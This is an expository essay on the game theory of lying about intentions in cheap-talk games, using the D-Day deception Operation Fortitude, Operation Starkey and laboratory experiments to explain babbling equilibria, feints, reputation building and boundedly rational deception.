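# Lying about intentions in cheap-talk games: rational and boundedly rational deception

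## The puzzle of a free lie that works

In economics, cheap talk is a message that is free to send, binds no one, and cannot be verified. A cheap-talk game has a Sender, who speaks, and a Receiver, who hears the message and then acts. The message may concern a fact the Sender knows, or it may be an intention message, a statement about what the Sender will do next. Intention messages between enemies are puzzling because the Sender gains whenever the Receiver guesses wrong. Both of them know this, and a false announcement is as easy to make as a true one, so it is hard to see why the Receiver would listen or why the Sender would bother to speak. Yet people do announce false plans to their enemies, and the enemies sometimes believe them. The economist Vincent Crawford modeled how this can happen in *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), taking his leading example from the Second World War.

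### Fortitude and Starkey

On 6 June 1944 the Allies began landing almost 133,000 soldiers in Normandy. They had spent months persuading the German high command to expect them in the Pas-de-Calais, the stretch of French coast across the Strait of Dover. This deception, Operation Fortitude South, centred on a largely fictitious army group, the First United States Army Group (FUSAG). FUSAG had a real and famous commander, General George Patton, and 150,000 simulated troops in eastern England, according to Bacon's *Second World War Deception* (1998). English Heritage's *D-Day Deception* lists props that included landing craft made of scaffolding tube, wood, canvas and empty 40-gallon barrels. Signallers in the tunnels under Dover Castle sent coded radio messages around the clock without knowing what they meant. German spies whom the British had caught and turned into double agents sent reports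 to match.

Before the landing, the Allies' story was that they would invade at Calais in late July. Afterwards, their story was that Normandy was a feint to draw in the German reserves, and that FUSAG would strike at Calais once the reserves had left. The Germans continued to believe in an attack at Calais even with a real invasion under way in Normandy. On 9 June Hitler ordered the Fifteenth Army, which was guarding the Pas-de-Calais, to move to Normandy. The Allies read the order through Ultra, their decryption of German radio traffic, and had a double agent report that FUSAG was about to sail. On 11 June Hitler reversed the order. The Fifteenth Army then waited until 25 July for an attack that never came. Bacon counts 19 divisions, some of them understrength, that the Germans held back in this way, though he places them in Belgium and Holland.

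Historians still disagree about which part of the deception made it succeed. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *D-Day's Bodyguard of Lies* (2024) reports lasting scepticism that any German saw the inflatable equipment, and a rival view that the incompetence of German intelligence explains most of the result. There is better evidence that the agents' reports mattered than that the props did. Field Marshal von Rundstedt, who commanded in the west, cited the reports of the double agent "Garbo" in his accounts of meetings with Field Marshal Keitel, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South*.

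Nine months earlier, the Allies had tried much the same thing and failed. Operation Starkey, in September 1943, was a sham British and Canadian landing near Boulogne, also in the Pas-de-Calais. The planners hoped to keep German forces away from Italy, where the real landing was taking place at Salerno, and to lure the German air force into a large battle. The Germans sent no reconnaissance flights, fighters or ships, and they kept moving divisions out of northern France, ten in all. According to HistoryNet, Churchill had doubted the plan when he first saw it because it did not have "enough substance". The Royal Navy refused to risk two battleships as bait. General Ira Eaker of the US Eighth Air Force thought the operation would waste his bombers and bargained his commitment down from 2,300 heavy-bomber sorties to 300, although his crews eventually flew 1,841 bomber sorties.

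Bacon attributes the failure to a German leadership that did not expect an invasion of western Europe in 1943, and to Allied commanders who committed too few resources to making the threat look real. That fits the facts, but an enemy's failure to react is hard to interpret. The German air force was busy over Italy and could not have done much at Boulogne anyway. Eaker concluded that the Germans had been too weak to react and planned bolder raids on Germany, but the Americans lost 148 bombers in one week that October. In 1944 the Allies could use Ultra to see how the Germans were taking the story, and a Sender with such feedback is in a much stronger position than one who has to guess.

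In both deceptions, German officers with much the same evidence also disagreed about whether to trust it. Rundstedt believed in the landing at Boulogne in 1943 and was angry with the high command for taking away his divisions. In 1944 Field Marshal Rommel, a veteran of many deceptions in North Africa, was suspicious because German aircraft could easily fly over FUSAG's supposed camps, while the air defences over southern England were nearly impenetrable.

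### Two puzzles

In his lecture slides, *Deceived while Rational?* (2019), Crawford reduces this history to a message and two choices, though he concedes that what really happened was much more complex. He treats the phantom army as approximately cheap talk because its cost was small compared with what was at stake and its literal meaning was clearly that the Allies were coming to Calais. An undefended Calais was a better target for the Allies than an undefended Normandy. It lay on the direct line from London to the Ruhr and Berlin, it was close to the port of Antwerp, and the short crossing gave fighters from Britain more time overhead (HistoryNet). The Germans knew this as well as the Allies did.

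Why, then, did the Germans let an easily faked message from an enemy influence them at all? And if the Allies expected the Germans to believe it, why did they not feint at Normandy and invade at Calais, the more valuable target?

History suggests an answer to each question, but neither answer is sufficient. On the question of trust, the Germans thought they were hearing from their own spies rather than from an enemy, which is a real difference between Fortitude and the simple model. But a prudent spymaster knows that the other side turns spies, and has to consider whether the enemy wrote each report. Deciding whether to believe Garbo therefore raised the same problem as deciding whether to believe the Allies.

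The usual explanation for the choice of Normandy is that the Germans already expected a landing at Calais and had built their strongest fixed defences there. A deceiver does best to reinforce what the victim already believes, and no feint could have moved those defences. This explains why the Allies chose Normandy given what the Germans believed, but not why the Germans kept believing it when they could work out that the Allies would reason this way.

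Crawford also gives an invented example. Professor Gamma wants a book review from Alpha, who is known to be unable to refuse a favour at dinner. Alpha prefers to dine on Sundays and Gamma on Saturdays, and each knows the other's preference. On Saturday morning Alpha emails Gamma that he "hopes" to dine on Sunday, and then books a table for Saturday. If Gamma believes him, Alpha avoids the request but dines on the day he likes less. Had he written "Saturday" and been believed, he could have dined in peace on Sunday. The example is not evidence of how people behave, but it shows that the puzzle can arise without fortifications.

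### The vocabulary of games

In game theory, a *game* is any situation in which the choices of two or more players jointly determine how well each does. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan. For the Receiver of a message, this is a rule, such as "defend whichever place the message names", rather than a single act. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. When the outcome is uncertain, players compare average payoffs weighted by probability. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is always the other's loss.

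Here is the invasion as a zero-sum game, with illustrative numbers and no messages yet. A landing on a defended coast gains the Allies nothing. A landing on an undefended coast is worth 2 at Calais and 1 in Normandy. The entries are the Allies' payoffs, and the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain.

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | 0 | 2 |
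| **Allies attack Normandy** | 1 | 0 |

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against what the other player is doing. If the Germans defend Calais, the Allies' best response is to attack Normandy. But then the Germans' best response is to defend Normandy, the Allies' best response to that is to attack Calais, and the cycle repeats. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. No pair of fixed choices in this game is a Nash equilibrium, because one side would always do better by switching.

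The solution is a *mixed strategy*, in which a player picks at random with set probabilities. Suppose the Allies attack Calais with probability *p*. If the Germans defend Calais, they lose 1 whenever the attack comes in Normandy, or 1 − *p* on average. If they defend Normandy, they lose 2*p* on average. These losses are equal when *p* = 1/3, so the Germans then have no reason to prefer either defence. If the Germans defend Calais with probability *q*, the Allies gain an average of 2(1 − *q*) by attacking Calais and *q* by attacking Normandy, which are equal when *q* = 2/3. In equilibrium, the Allies therefore attack Calais one time in three, the Germans defend it two times in three, and the Allies gain 2/3 on average.

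In this equilibrium, the Allies land less often at Calais, though they would rather take it, because the Germans guard it more. The historical outcome, a landing in Normandy while the Germans are at Calais, has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The reverse, a landing at Calais while the Germans are in Normandy, has a probability of only 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The choice of Normandy can therefore be partly explained without any lying.

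The lie itself is even harder to explain. Letting the Allies make a free announcement before the attack does not change the equilibrium outcome, because fully rational enemies ignore such announcements. On this theory, Patton's phantom army should have made no difference. Crawford suggests that the theory may assume too much. Nash equilibrium assumes that each player chooses sensibly given his beliefs, a fairly modest assumption. It also assumes that the players' beliefs about each other are correct, which Crawford calls "far stronger". Two enemies meeting once, in a situation new to both, have no obvious way to form correct beliefs about each other's strategies.

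### Lies about plans, and deception without lies

A lie about a plan differs from a lie about a fact because the liar can still change the plan. Crawford's example of misreporting a fact is Henry Blodget, a Merrill Lynch analyst during the internet bubble. Blodget kept his favourable public rating on LifeMinders while its share price fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, though he was contemptuous of the stock in private emails to fellow analysts. The firm's prospects did not depend on what Blodget did next, so only the investor had a choice left to make. The Allies, by contrast, could still go to Calais after announcing it, so the Germans had to guess what the Allies would decide.

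Unlike the two sides on D-Day, an analyst and an investor share some interests. Other things being equal, both would like the investor to sell on bad news, which also gives the investor some reason to listen.

A general who announces an attack on Calais, means it, and changes his mind overnight has not lied. The simplest way to handle such cases is to assume that the Sender has already settled on a plan when sending the message. The message is then a lie if it names an action other than the planned one.

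Lying depends on the Sender's plan and deception on what the Receiver comes to believe, so a message can do one without the other. Starkey was a lie that deceived hardly anyone. Crawford takes his example of a truth that deceives from Luo Guanzhong's novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao is fleeing and can take the easy Main Road or the miserable Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming lies in wait along the Huarong Road and lights campfires there, which effectively tells Cao Cao where the ambush is. But Cao Cao has read in the military texts that a weak position calls for a show of force, so he takes the fires for a bluff, chooses the Huarong Road, and walks into the ambush.

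Kongming told the truth and the Allies lied, but in both cases the enemy ended up in the wrong place. Both also won in the less attractive of the two possible ways, as Kongming would have preferred to fight on the Main Road. A good account of Fortitude should also explain Kongming's campfires by showing when a Sender does better with a lie and when with the truth. That must depend on whether the Receiver is likely to believe the message, as Rundstedt did in 1943, or infer the opposite, as Cao Cao did.

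Crawford's answer is that some Senders and Receivers follow simple rules, such as always lying or always believing. Fully rational players know roughly how common these simple players are but cannot tell whether they are facing one. The message then matters. Depending on how common the simple players are, a rational Sender either exploits the simple Receivers without fooling the rational ones, or acts unpredictably in a way that leaves no one open to exploitation.

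## Why a fully rational enemy ignores free messages

Crawford's own version of the invasion game replaces the 2 in the earlier table with a variable, *a*. The Sender (the Allies) chooses between attacking Calais (U) and attacking Normandy (D). The Receiver (the Germans) chooses between defending Normandy (L) and defending Calais (R). Attacking an undefended Normandy is still worth 1 to the Sender, and attacking an undefended Calais is worth *a*, which is greater than 1. The Sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

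| | L: defend Normandy | R: defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| **U: attack Calais** | *a*, −*a* | 0, 0 |
| **D: attack Normandy** | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

### The only equilibrium

Let *p* be the probability that the Sender attacks Calais. A Receiver who defends Normandy loses *ap* on average, and one who defends Calais loses 1 − *p*.

If *ap* is larger than 1 − *p*, the Receiver defends Calais for certain, so the Sender does best to attack Normandy for certain. But that makes *p* zero, so *ap* is no longer larger. If *ap* is smaller, the Receiver defends Normandy for certain, so the Sender attacks Calais for certain. That makes *p* one, so *ap* is no longer smaller. Therefore *ap* must equal 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/(1 + *a*).

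A Sender who mixes like this must find both targets equally good. As in the earlier example, this determines the Receiver's mixture, in which L also has probability 1/(1 + *a*). The Sender then gains *a*/(1 + *a*) on average, which is the *value* of the game.

Either side can secure the game's value without knowing anything about the other. A Sender who attacks Calais with probability 1/(1 + *a*) gains *a*/(1 + *a*) on average, whichever coast the Receiver defends. A Receiver who defends Normandy with probability 1/(1 + *a*) loses the same amount on average, whichever coast the Sender attacks.

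### Why a better Calais draws fewer attacks

The Allies attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + *a*), so they attack it less often as their potential gain there, *a*, rises.

| *a* | Sender attacks Calais | Receiver defends Calais | Sender's average gain | Landing in Normandy, defence at Calais | Landing at Calais, defence in Normandy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
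| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

In a mixed equilibrium, the Sender's probabilities must keep the Receiver indifferent between guarding Calais and guarding Normandy, so they depend on what the Receiver stands to lose rather than on the Sender's own payoffs. When *a* rises, the Receiver loses more if Calais is attacked while unguarded. If the Sender kept attacking Calais as often as before, the Receiver would always guard it. The Sender must therefore attack Calais less often to give the Receiver any reason to guard Normandy. The Sender still gains from the rise in *a*, but mostly through attacks on Normandy, which the Receiver leaves open more often in order to guard Calais.

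At *a* = 1.5, the standard theory makes the historical outcome the most likely of the four, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but it gets the Germans' beliefs wrong. In this equilibrium, they think Normandy is the more likely target, at 60%, and lean towards guarding Calais only because a mistake there would be 50% more damaging. The real high command thought Calais was the more likely target. The Germans in the equilibrium judge the odds correctly, so if they lose, it is because of bad luck and not because they were deceived.

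### Adding a message

Now let the Sender announce "Calais" or "Normandy" before the two sides choose. The announcement is free and always arrives as sent. Crawford argues that it makes no difference. If the Receiver could learn anything useful from the message, the Receiver would use it to lose less. Because the game is zero-sum, the Sender would then gain less, and would do better with a message that revealed nothing.

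Suppose *a* = 1.5 and the Allies say "Calais" half the time. They attack Calais with probability 0.5 after saying "Calais" and with probability 0.3 after saying "Normandy". Overall they still attack Calais 40% of the time, as in equilibrium, but Germans who know these habits will defend whichever coast the Allies name. The Germans then lose 0.5 on average after "Calais" and 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 after "Normandy", so the Allies average 0.475 when they could have had 0.6. If the Allies swap the two habits, so that they lean towards lying, the Germans defend the coast that was not named and lose the same amount.

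The full proof has to rule out every other arrangement as well. Write *v* for the value, *a*/(1 + *a*).

1. The Receiver can ignore the message and defend Normandy with probability 1/(1 + *a*), which holds the Sender to *v*. In equilibrium the Receiver does at least this well, so the Sender averages no more than *v*.
2. The Sender can say anything at all and then attack Calais with probability 1/(1 + *a*), which secures *v*. So in equilibrium the Sender averages exactly *v*.
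3. Each message the Sender actually uses must also bring exactly *v*. If one brought more than another, the Sender would send only the better one.
4. Suppose the Sender attacks Calais with a probability *p* above 1/(1 + *a*) after saying "Calais". In equilibrium the Receiver knows this, defends Calais and loses 1 − *p*, which is less than *v*. If *p* is below 1/(1 + *a*), the Receiver defends Normandy and loses *ap*, which is also less than *v*. Both cases contradict step 3. The same reasoning applies to "Normandy", so an attack on Calais is equally likely after either message, and the message carries no information.
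5. The Receiver's defence cannot depend on the message either. If the Receiver defended Normandy more often than 1/(1 + *a*) after hearing "Calais", the Sender could say "Calais", go there, and average more than *v*. If the Receiver defended it less often, the Sender could say "Calais" and land in Normandy. This holds even for a message that the Sender never uses, because the Sender could start using it.

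Game theorists call such an outcome a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the Receiver ignores them. The survey *Signaling Games* (2007) explains why every cheap-talk game with an equilibrium has one of this kind, even when the two players want exactly the same thing. The Sender loses nothing by talking at random when the Receiver ignores the messages, and the Receiver is right to ignore random messages. The five steps prove that games between enemies have no other kind of equilibrium.

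The standard theory allows lies, but only lies that deceive no one. For example, the Allies could announce "Calais" every time in a babbling equilibrium. At *a* = 1.5 the announcement would be literally false 60% of the time, but the Germans would learn nothing from it and be no worse off for it.

### When interests partly agree

Free messages can carry information when the players' interests overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a Sender who knows a number and a Receiver who has to act on it, much like Blodget and his investor. Both want a higher action when the number is higher, but the Sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the Receiver does. In every equilibrium, the Sender in effect divides the possible numbers into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true one. Suppose all numbers between 0 and 1 are equally likely,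 the Receiver's ideal action equals the true number, the Sender's ideal is 0.1 higher, and each player's loss is the squared distance between the action and that player's ideal. The most informative equilibrium then has two reports, "low" for numbers up to 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The Receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. A Sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so is indifferent between the two reports. Finer reports become possible if the players' ideals are close enough together, and if the ideals are 0.25 or more apart, the only equilibrium is babbling. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) found mistakes in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a sound proof. The Receiver in this model gets vague reports and reads them correctly, so the model does not explain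 deception either, and people in experiments exaggerate and believe more than it predicts.

### What the argument takes for granted

The babbling proof requires that the two sides have opposed interests and that both know it. A Receiver who thought the Sender might be a friend would have some reason to listen. So would one who saw a feint that tied up real divisions, because that message would not be free. Fortitude fits the premise fairly well, since the Germans knew the Allies were their enemy, although they didn't know that Garbo was working for the Allies.

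Step 4 relies on a more doubtful premise, that the Receiver *knows* how often the Sender attacks Calais after each message. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) study what players need to know for their beliefs to form an equilibrium. They treat a mixed strategy as a belief about another player's action, which they call a *conjecture*, rather than as a roll of the dice. On this reading, the Allies have settled on one coast, and the 40% is what the Germans believe about their choice. A fact is *mutually known* if every player knows it. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that, with two players, if the payoffs, the players' rationality and their conjectures are all mutually known, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

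To see the proof in the invasion game, suppose the Germans think either coast might be the target. They know that the Allies are rational and what the Allies expect them to do, so each attack they consider possible must be a best response to that expectation. Both attacks can be best responses only if the Allies think the Germans will defend Normandy with probability 1/(1 + *a*). The same reasoning from the Allies' side determines what the Germans believe. If the Germans were instead certain of one target, they would defend it, and the Allies, knowing this, would attack the other.

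These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can stumble into an equilibrium by accident. But Aumann and Brandenburger show by examples that the theorem fails if any one of the conditions is left out, and it is a lot to expect enemies to know each other's conjectures. Suppose the Germans are certain of an attack on Calais because they think the Allies expect Normandy to be defended. The Allies actually expect Calais to be defended, so they land in Normandy. Both sides respond rationally to their beliefs, and the Germans are badly wrong only about what the Allies think and will therefore do. In 1944 only the Allies, through Ultra, had even a partial view of what the other side believed.

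A defender of the standard theory can fairly reply that a Receiver in a zero-sum game does not need correct beliefs to be safe, because defending Normandy with probability 1/(1 + *a*) limits the loss to *v* against any Sender, honest or not. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, gives a related reason to think that the case for equilibrium is strongest between enemies. If I know that you are rational and will predict my strategy correctly, I should choose the strategy that does best for me after you respond to it. In a zero-sum game this is the safe mixture, and if we both choose it, both predictions are correct. In many other games the same reasoning leads to a contradiction. For example, if two people want to meet but prefer different places, each goes to his own favourite because he is confident that the other will predict this and join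 him, and they miss each other.

This shows that the equilibrium assumptions are coherent for the invasion game, but not that real enemies satisfy them or that a rational player would choose the safe mixture. That mixture loses 0.6 on average at *a* = 1.5, whatever the Allies do. A German commander who puts the chance of an attack on Calais at 50% expects to lose only 0.5 by defending it outright, so given that belief he should do so. Mixing is among his best choices only if he puts the chance at exactly 40%, and even then it is no better than defending either coast outright. The survey chapter *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* reviews results of this type and finds them unsatisfactory as a justification for Nash equilibrium.

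Experience could replace this reasoning about beliefs. If the same two sides played hundreds of times, the Germans could count how often an announcement of Calais preceded an attack there, and exploit any pattern until the Allies dropped it. With enough repetition under stable conditions, Crawford remarks, "even amoebas can learn" to play an equilibrium. But the Allies were going to invade France only once, and Starkey was the nearest precedent. In a new situation, the players have to work out the equilibrium by reasoning, which is circular because each side's correct probability depends on the other's. Crawford doubts that people naturally reason this way.

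Crawford keeps most of these premises. In his model the underlying payoffs are still strictly opposed, the message is free and clear, and the players meet once. But he drops the premise that each side knows the other to be fully rational. He calls players who follow simple rules Mortal and fully rational players Sophisticated. Sophisticated players still hold correct beliefs about one another's strategies, so Crawford's own criticism of equilibrium also applies to part of his model.

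That change breaks the proof at step 1, which relies on every Receiver playing so as to lose no more than *v*. A Mortal Receiver who believes what he hears doesn't do this. If the population has enough such Receivers, a Sender can average more than *v*, and his gain now depends on which message he sends.

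## How fully rational players can still be deceived

Economists who explain deception without giving up full rationality have dropped other premises of the babbling proof. Some make the misleading signal costly, and others leave the Receiver unsure whether the Sender is an enemy.

### Feints with real forces

In *Feints*, Hendricks and McAfee (2006) study an attacker who misleads with force rather than words. The attacker divides a fixed force between two places. The defender cannot see the division, but receives a report naming one of the places as the main threat. The report is always right if the whole force is in one place, and is less reliable the more evenly the force is divided. The defender then divides a force of the same size between them. In the simplest military version, only one of the battles matters, and the attacker's payoff is its force there minus the defender's.

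Their business example is the Tidewater pipeline of 1879. A group of Pennsylvania oil producers ran fake surveys so that Standard Oil would not know which route to block. If they had planned to build along the surveyed route, they would have wanted Standard Oil to look elsewhere. In most economic models of signalling, by contrast, every Sender wants to look like the same type, such as the efficient firm or the able worker. Slantchev (2010) points out in *Feigning Weakness* that wars can contain both motives. A strong state wants to prove its strength while bargaining, but it can gain from surprise in battle if the enemy thinks it is weak.

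Let *x* be the share of the attacker's force at the real target, and *p*(*x*) the probability that the report names that target. If the defender sends everything to the place named, the attacker gains *x* − *p*(*x*) on average. Moving some force to the other place lowers both *x*, which reduces the gain, and *p*(*x*), which increases it, so the attacker's best plan depends on which falls faster. Hendricks and McAfee call the signal *noisy* if *p*(*x*) is below *x* whenever *x* is above one half, and *revealing* if *p*(*x*) is above *x* over that range.

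With the noisy signal *p*(*x*) = ½ + ½(2*x* − 1)³, a small diversion confuses the defender a great deal. Because *x* − *p*(*x*) is largest at *x* = 0.79, the attacker always sends 79% of his force to the real target and uses the rest as a feint. The report is still right 60% of the time, so the defender does best to follow it completely. Crawford, discussing an earlier draft of the paper, calls this a full-defence equilibrium. Hedging by leaving some force at the other place would help the attacker.

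With the revealing signal *p*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³, an attacker who diverts a tenth of his force hides very little, because the report is still right 97% of the time. If the defender trusts the report, the attacker does better to send most of his force to the wrong place and make the real attack with the rest. But if he always did that, the defender would learn to guard the place the report did not name, so the attacker has to randomise. He attacks with everything 41% of the time, and the other 59% he attacks with a quarter of his force and uses the rest for the feint. The defender sends 17/18 of his force to the place named and 1/18 to the other. The all-out attack then gains 1 − 17/18 = 1/18. The report names the real target after a feint with probability 5/32, so the feint gains 1/4 − (5/32 × 17/18 + 27/32 × 1/18), which is also 1/18.

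The table gives the results for a defender who cares only about the average outcome. Hendricks and McAfee derive the two extremes and the zero between them. The other rows are the two examples above.

| Signal | Chance that it names the place holding 75% of the force | Attacker's force at the real target | Defender's force at the place named | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost pure noise | 50% | nearly all | all | 0.50 |
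| Noisy | 56% | 79% | all | 0.19 |
| Borderline, *p*(*x*) = *x* | 75% | any share | all | 0 |
| Revealing | 84% | 100% or 25% | 94% | 0.06 |
| Almost perfect | 100% | 100% or just under 50% | 75% | 0.25 |

Less noise hurts the attacker in the upper half of the table, because it is harder to hide, but helps him in the lower half, because a sharper signal is easier to fake. If the defender's reconnaissance reliably identifies the larger force, the attacker needs to divert only slightly more than half of his own force to produce a false report, and can use almost half for the real attack. To allow for this, the defender keeps a quarter of his force away from the place named in the report, which makes an all-out attack more profitable.

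Babbling cannot occur in this model. If the defender ignored the report, the attacker would have no reason to waste force on a feint, and the report would then be worth acting on.

### Does the feints model explain Fortitude?

Hendricks and McAfee offer the Normandy landing as an example of the noisy case, and say their analysis prompted Crawford to write his own paper. Crawford objects to their model as an account of Fortitude because faking an army cost little, the two coasts were not alike, and the model depends on a balance of mixed strategies too delicate for an event that would happen only once.

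The model assumes that a feint uses up force, which fits only part of the operation. Hendricks and McAfee report that two bombs were dropped on Calais for every one on Normandy, and that real troops held large manoeuvres near the phantom army. The bombers sent to Calais could have been used over Normandy. Garbo's reports, however, took almost nothing away from the landing, and they are the part of the deception that has the best evidence of success. The model needs its assumption, because if a feint used up no force, the game would again be cheap talk between enemies.

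Hendricks and McAfee partly answer the objection about the coasts by reporting that an earlier version allowed the targets to differ in value, with Calais the easier one, and that the equilibrium kept the same general form. But the model with two identical targets doesn't explain why the Allies feinted at Calais and landed in Normandy rather than the reverse, because it makes the two equally likely. Any preference for Normandy would have to come from unequal payoffs, as it did in the invasion game without messages.

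The objection that the equilibrium is delicate is strongest in the revealing case. A defender who cares only about averages learns nothing from the report and is indifferent between all defences, yet has to choose exactly the division of force that keeps the attacker indifferent too. The noisy case is less delicate because, once the attacker has a target, each side has a single best division of its force and would lose by departing from it. Only the choice of target is random, and on Aumann and Brandenburger's interpretation, that randomness is just the defender's uncertainty about the choice.

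Another difficulty seems more serious. In the noisy equilibrium, the defender is right to follow the report because it is correct about the target more often than not. On this account, the Germans correctly interpreted a usually truthful signal and were unlucky. That may be true of aerial photographs and radio traffic, which partly reflect where the troops are, but Garbo wrote whatever the British wanted.

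### An enemy with a good reputation

The Germans listened to Garbo because they thought he was on their side. Sobel (1985) shows in *A Theory of Credibility* how a rational Receiver can come to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The Sender knows something useful and advises the Receiver repeatedly. He may be a friend, who wants what the Receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Accurate advice makes him more credible, so an enemy can gain by telling the truth while little is at stake and lying when the stake is large enough.

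Two rounds are enough to show the calculation. In each round the truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the Sender announces one of them. The Receiver then picks any number from 0 to 1 and loses the square of its distance from the truth, multiplied by the stake. The Sender is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains what the Receiver loses. The Receiver initially considers the two equally likely. The stake is 1 in the first round and 4 in the second, and between rounds the Receiver learns whether the first announcement was true.

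Let *d* be the probability of a lie in the first round. The Receiver's best choice is to stop a distance *d* short of the number announced.

1. An enemy who lies at once gains (1 − *d*)². The lie exposes him, so in the second round the Receiver ignores him and picks ½, which gives him 4 × ¼ = 1.
2. An enemy who tells the truth gains only *d*². But the Receiver now thinks him a friend with probability ½/(1 − *d*), and by lying in the second round he gains four times the square of that, or 1/(1 − *d*)².
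3. In equilibrium the two plans are equally good. Setting (1 − *d*)² + 1 equal to *d*² + 1/(1 − *d*)² gives (1 − *d*)³ = ½, so *d* is 0.21.

Half of the Senders are enemies, and only enemies lie. An enemy lies in the first round 41% of the time. The other 59% of the time he tells the truth, which raises the Receiver's confidence that he is not an enemy from 50% to 63%, and then he lies in the second round, when more is at stake. If the second stake is 20 instead of 4, he tells the truth in the first round 85% of the time.

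German intelligence ran a scheme of this kind against Moscow in the Second World War. It took over the radio transmitters of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept them running. At first it sent accurate and even important information, presumably so that Moscow would go on trusting the network. Moscow knew that the Germans could locate transmitters. A Receiver who knows this can still be persuaded by a run of good reports, as long as some networks really are loyal. This partly explains why a prudent spymaster would believe Garbo, which the one-shot invasion game leaves unexplained. However, the model needs a Sender whose loyalty is in doubt, and the Allies themselves were known enemies.

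In the two-round game, a single lie destroys the Sender's credibility. Roland Benabou and Guy Laroque, in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), extend Sobel's model to Senders whose own information is imperfect. A wrong forecast may then be an honest mistake, so an insider or a market guru can mislead investors repeatedly without ever being fully found out. An analyst like Blodget can likewise pass off a lie as a mistake, unless someone reads the emails in which he said what he really believed.

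### Testing the model in Paris

The economists David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel ran a longer version of this game with 417 participants in a Paris laboratory between 2007 and 2019. Each game had twenty rounds, and the fifth counted five times as much as any other. In a standard session, ten Receivers faced two computers that always told the truth and eight human Senders, who earned more the further the Receivers were from it. Receivers played five games, each with a randomly assigned Sender, and learned after every round whether the message had been true. The experimenters told them what proportion of Senders were computers and that human Senders lied about half the time overall, but not what the human Senders were paid for.

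The natural deceptive tactic is to tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. If everyone were fully rational, human Senders would use it about 14% of the time. More frequent use would make Receivers too suspicious in the fifth round for the tactic to be worthwhile. Senders actually used it 28% of the time, and it earned more than the alternatives, averaging 361 points over the first five rounds compared with 292 for Senders who lied earlier. In equilibrium, the two averages should be equal.

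The Receivers made this possible. After four true messages, a rational Receiver's doubt should rise from 8% in the fourth round to 35% in the fifth. The average Receiver's doubt stayed at about 29% in both rounds, which was more than necessary in the fourth and too little in the fifth. Of the 212 Receiver records with no lie in the first four rounds, 57% showed trust that held steady or grew through the fifth, and only 24% showed a sudden increase in caution in that round. The cautious Receivers had higher expected earnings, at 695 points against 615.

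Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by *coarse* reasoning. A coarse Receiver knows that human Senders lie half the time on average, and assumes that each message from a human has a 50% chance of being a lie, regardless of the round or the earlier messages. On this assumption, a human Sender tells the truth four times in a row with probability 1/16. As 80% of Senders are human, the Receiver concludes after four truths that the Sender is human with probability (0.8 × 1/16) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16), or 20%, and will lie in the fifth round with half that probability, 10%. The Receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly but to the wrong model of the Sender. If a quarter of the human Senders are rational and save their first lie for the fifth round, the true chance of a lie is 50%.

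Ettinger and Jehiel chose the figure of one quarter to fit the Senders' behaviour, so the match with the 28% is no great achievement. It is more impressive that the same figure roughly predicts the share of cautious Receivers. The variants are mixed:

- When only 10% of the Senders were computers, full rationality predicted a fall in the deceptive tactic to about 7.5%. Its frequency stayed near 25%, as the coarse model predicts.
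- When the fifth round counted ten times as much, full rationality predicted a rise to 18%. The frequency fell from 28% to 19%, which is the wrong direction for that theory but almost exactly its predicted level.
- When the game ended after the fifth round, Senders used the tactic only 5% of the time, and neither theory explains why.
- When Receivers knew the Senders' payoffs, the frequency was 19%, and from the third game onwards the tactic no longer earned significantly more than the others.

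Telling people the overall rate of lying also encourages them to reason from it, so the experiment may exaggerate how common coarse reasoning is. People also learned as they played. In the last two standard games, 30% of the Receivers who had already fallen for the tactic became cautious in the fifth round, compared with 3% of those who had not. Coarse reasoning therefore seems to describe newcomers well but experienced players poorly, so it applies better to an event such as D-Day than to an analyst with a long public record.

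### What counts as deception

In the rational version of the reputation game, the Receiver knows exactly how often enemies lie in each round. The Receiver can still be deceived under the definitions in Sobel's (2020) *Lying and Deception in Games*.

A message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning that the Sender believes to be false. It is deceptive if the Sender could have sent another one that would have left the Receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. Formally, write μ(*m*) for the Receiver's beliefs after message *m*. Then *m* is deceptive if some other message *n* leaves the truth with a positive probability and

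μ(*m*) = *p* μ(*n*) + (1 − *p*) ρ,

where *p* is less than 1 and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the truth no chance at all. In other words, *m* has the same effect as *n* with some pure error mixed in. When there are only two possibilities, this just means that *m* makes the truth seem less likely than *n* would have.

Lies in a babbling equilibrium are therefore not deceptive, but the enemy in the two-round game deceives the Receiver by telling the truth. His true announcement leaves the Receiver 63% confident that he is a friend, whereas a lie would have revealed him as an enemy.

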